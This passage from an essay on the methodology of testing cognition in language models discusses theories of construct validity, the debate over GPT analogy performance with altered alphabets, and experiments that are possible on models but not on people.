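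New tests would still need converging evidence. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, which supposedly measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on other intelligence benchmarks. If those benchmarks actually measure the amount of computation used in training, the agreement suggests that IntelliBench does too. They advise looking for results that would be a strange coincidence if the theory were false. A good converging operation has the same aim, so they reject only one way of applying the principle.

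Dropping human tests would not be enough to solve the problem either. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that patterns in the choice of what to measure, the tasks and the scoring undermined the benchmarks' conclusions.

Hussain and colleagues reject some critics' claim that there is nothing to test because a language model is "just" a next-token predictor or "just" a machine. By the same reasoning, they reply, humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. A simple objective can produce a complex system, and most current models are also trained further on other objectives. Defining cognition as something only humans have would rule models out, but researchers learned a great deal about animals by refusing to define it that way. Hussain and colleagues also ask for consistent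 standards. If an elementary mistake shows that a model has no cognition, then the many fallacies and illusions people are prone to should count against human cognition too.

This reply is a good reason to do the experiments, but it does not explain how to interpret them. Sühr and Da Pelo object to particular inferences, not to the idea of machine cognition, and Hussain and colleagues do not argue that models have cognition.

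### Three theories of what makes a test valid

What converging evidence can establish depends partly on what it means for a test to be valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three theories of validity.

According to the *causal* theory, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning exists in the system and differences in reasoning cause differences in scores. On this theory, agreement between tests is only a clue, because a shared confound could also produce it. Researchers still have to show what causes the agreement.

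The *inferential* theory of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane is about whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that its score on a reasoning test predicts how well it fills them in. Agreement with other reasoning tests may help, but how much agreement the user needs depends on the purpose.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the *nomological* theory in 1955, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observations. For example, reasoning should be related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence. This theory relies most on convergence, but it also requires test scores to be unrelated where the network predicts no relation.

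Freiesleben prefers the nomological theory for language models. The causal theory requires evidence that a model has something like reasoning, and studies of models' internal parts have mostly explained narrower things, such as how a model adds numbers. The inferential theory does little to clarify what reasoning is. Freiesleben recommends starting with an established theory of human abilities, designing tests of simple tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and combining the results into scores for broader abilities. Researchers can then check whether the scores are related as the theory predicts.

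If scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence are more closely related in models than the theory predicts, the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would often doubt the tests first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. That is sensible for a single surprising result. But larger models score better on most tests, so the two abilities may go together in models even if the tests are good. Researchers who always blamed the tests would never discover that abilities are organised differently in models and people. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may turn out to be different.

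A shared cause could also produce the relations that the network predicts. Freiesleben answers that fitting the network is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. The causal theory requires more than this fit, but researchers have the best chance of providing it with language models, because they can alter the supposed cause and see what happens. The work on how Llama tracks beliefs already goes beyond addition, though it explains only answers about simple stories.

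### The dispute over analogies

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy, using grids of digits, strings of letters, pairs of words, and stories. In a typical letter problem, "abc" changes to "abd", and the task is to change "pqrs" in the same way, which gives "pqrt". According to Mitchell's essay, GPT-3 came close to human accuracy on one kind of analogy and exceeded it on the others.

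An explanation that applies to only one kind of material could not account for all four results. Webb and colleagues had invented the digit task, but the training text might still have contained problems similar to many of the test problems. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Mitchell, therefore made up new alphabets. One alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j, so if "xylk" changes to "xylw", then "fztn" should change to "fztj". Lewis and Mitchell found that people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT models did substantially worse.

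This is a converging operation, because a model with a general ability to make analogies should still succeed, while one that relies on familiar sequences should fail. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the failures came from difficulty with counting. A model has to count to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Adults find the next letter in a printed list so easily that a psychologist might not think of it as an auxiliary demand.

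Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find the letters' positions. It did about as well as the 196 people they tested, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Its mistakes were also similar to people's. About 46% of them followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's study. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) offers a reason to allow code, arguing that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is not necessarily more lenient and may be a purer measure of the ability.

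However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer but let the version with code reason at length, which might have helped it with the analogies as well as the counting. Code also converts the altered alphabet into the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the kind of familiar sequence that altering the alphabet is supposed to remove. The version with code did only 120 problems, which may have been too few to detect a modest difference from people.

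A more direct check is to ask a model which letter follows "n" in the new alphabet. If it answers such questions correctly but still fails the analogies, difficulty with counting cannot fully explain the failures. Mitchell reports that GPT models were also usually less robust than people to changes in the digit and story problems, and counting seems unlikely to explain the failures with stories. All these results come from older GPT models, and newer ones may do much better.

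### What researchers can do with models but not people

Researchers can run some experiments on language models that would be impossible or unethical with people. These experiments can answer several of the objections, though each has limits.

Controlling the training text is the most direct answer to the gaming problem. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text would leave out false-belief tests and discussions of them. If both copies did equally well on new stories, exposure to the tests would not explain their success. But training large models from scratch is expensive, a filter may miss paraphrases of the tests, and only the companies that develop closed models can do this for them. Sühr and colleagues also mention the opposite approach, in which researchers train every model on the test task before comparing them, so that differences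 in earlier exposure matter less.

Researchers can also start every trial of a fixed copy of a model from the same state, whereas a person remembers the first test when taking the second. If researchers change one phrase and the answers reliably change, they know the phrase was responsible. This makes it easier to find auxiliary demands such as counting. Being able to repeat trials also partly answers the objection about related models, because researchers can run thousands of trials on one model and draw conclusions about that model alone. They would still need models with different origins to draw conclusions about language models in general.

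This advantage disappears if a company changes the model between tests. In June 2023 GPT-3.5 complied with Speed's request to pretend it was not an AI, but by late July it was refusing, citing ethical considerations. Some of the variation between Speed's sessions may therefore have come from updates to the model.

Intervening on a model's components helps with the problem of imitation, because two processes that give the same answers may respond differently when researchers change one of their parts. If Centaur does the two-step task by representing which options usually follow each first choice, reversing that representation should change its next choice in a predictable way. There would be no reason to expect that change in a model that only imitates typical sequences of choices. Training text is also less likely to enable a model to pass such a test, since descriptions of how people behave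 do not specify what should happen inside a network after an intervention.

None of these methods fully answers the objection that a test may measure different things in people and models. An intervention can show how a model does a task, but researchers would need similar knowledge of the human process to say that people do it the same way. Sixty years after Sternberg's experiments, they still cannot completely distinguish a serial memory search from a parallel one that mimics it. They can avoid this difficulty by limiting their claims to the model. For example, they can conclude that it keeps track of what each character has seen without claiming that it does so the way people do.
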